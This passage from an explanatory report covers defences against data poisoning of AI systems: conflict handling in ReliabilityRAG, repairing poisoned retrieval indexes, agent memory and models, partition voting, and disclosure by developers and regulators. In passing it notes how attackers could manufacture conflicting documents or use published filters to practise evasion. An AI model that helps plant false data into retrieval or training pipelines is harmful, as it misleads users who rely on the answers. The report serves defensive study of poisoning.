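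ReliabilityRAG does not yet do this. When equally large groups of documents disagree, it follows the group with the higher-ranked results. Shen and colleagues suggest that a later version could summarise each view or ask the user a question, but have not tested either. An attacker could still waste users' time by creating conflicts, but a user would lose a few minutes to each conflict, instead of losing the whole answer.

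### Repairing the damage

The right repair depends on where the false data is. If a chatbot is retrieving a false page, the company can remove the page from its index without changing the model. If an agent's memory contains a false note, restoring a copy saved before the note arrived removes the note and any later ones based on it, but the user also loses genuine notes from the same period.

When the fault is in the model, dated copies of the model help a developer find out when it appeared. If a false belief entered one of 16 successive versions and stayed there, the developer can find the first bad version in four tests, because testing the middle version each time rules out half of those remaining. The developer can then examine the data added for that version. But returning to the version before it discards everything true that the model has learned since, and the false pages may still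 be online when the next crawl begins.

This search works only if somebody knows which subject to test, since a general test can easily miss damage in a single subject. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest flagging subjects discussed mostly by low-ranked sites, and a developer could use those flags to choose which subjects to test. Finding people who can write the questions and know the answers is the expensive part, especially for local rules and small languages.

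Further training on clean data can weaken the effects of poisoning without training a new model from scratch. Fendley and colleagues describe one study in which this worked quite well, though it needed extra training and reliable data. Another study found that it does not protect against every attack. Training a new model from scratch is the most thorough repair, but it costs the most, and the new model will have the same fault if the poisoned documents stay in the data.

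Partition voting would reduce the retraining needed for some repairs. If investigators find one poisoned document, they have to retrain only the model whose slice contained it, which takes about 1% of the original training when there are 100 equal slices. If a flood reached every slice, they would have to retrain every model.

### What developers and public bodies disclose

Some companies, including DuckDuckGo, Reddit and Microsoft in the cases above, described how they handle poisoned information in systems already in use, but said little about training data. The leading AI companies keep their training pipelines private, so outsiders cannot check how they treat comments or weight sources.

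Developers who publish their data and filters, as the makers of Olmo 3 did, let outsiders measure such weaknesses. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can use the same information to choose sources and practise against the filters. Secrecy makes that harder, but users then have to trust the company's claim that its defences work.

Public bodies have mainly named the risk and described possible countermeasures. NIST's taxonomy covers defences as well as attacks, but it is guidance and does not oblige companies to use them. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of high-risk systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, although the law itself does not set how much poison a defence must stop. Such a figure would be hard to enforce with current tests because, as Ferentinos and colleagues note, most benchmarks measure a model's answers and not the quality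 of its training data.
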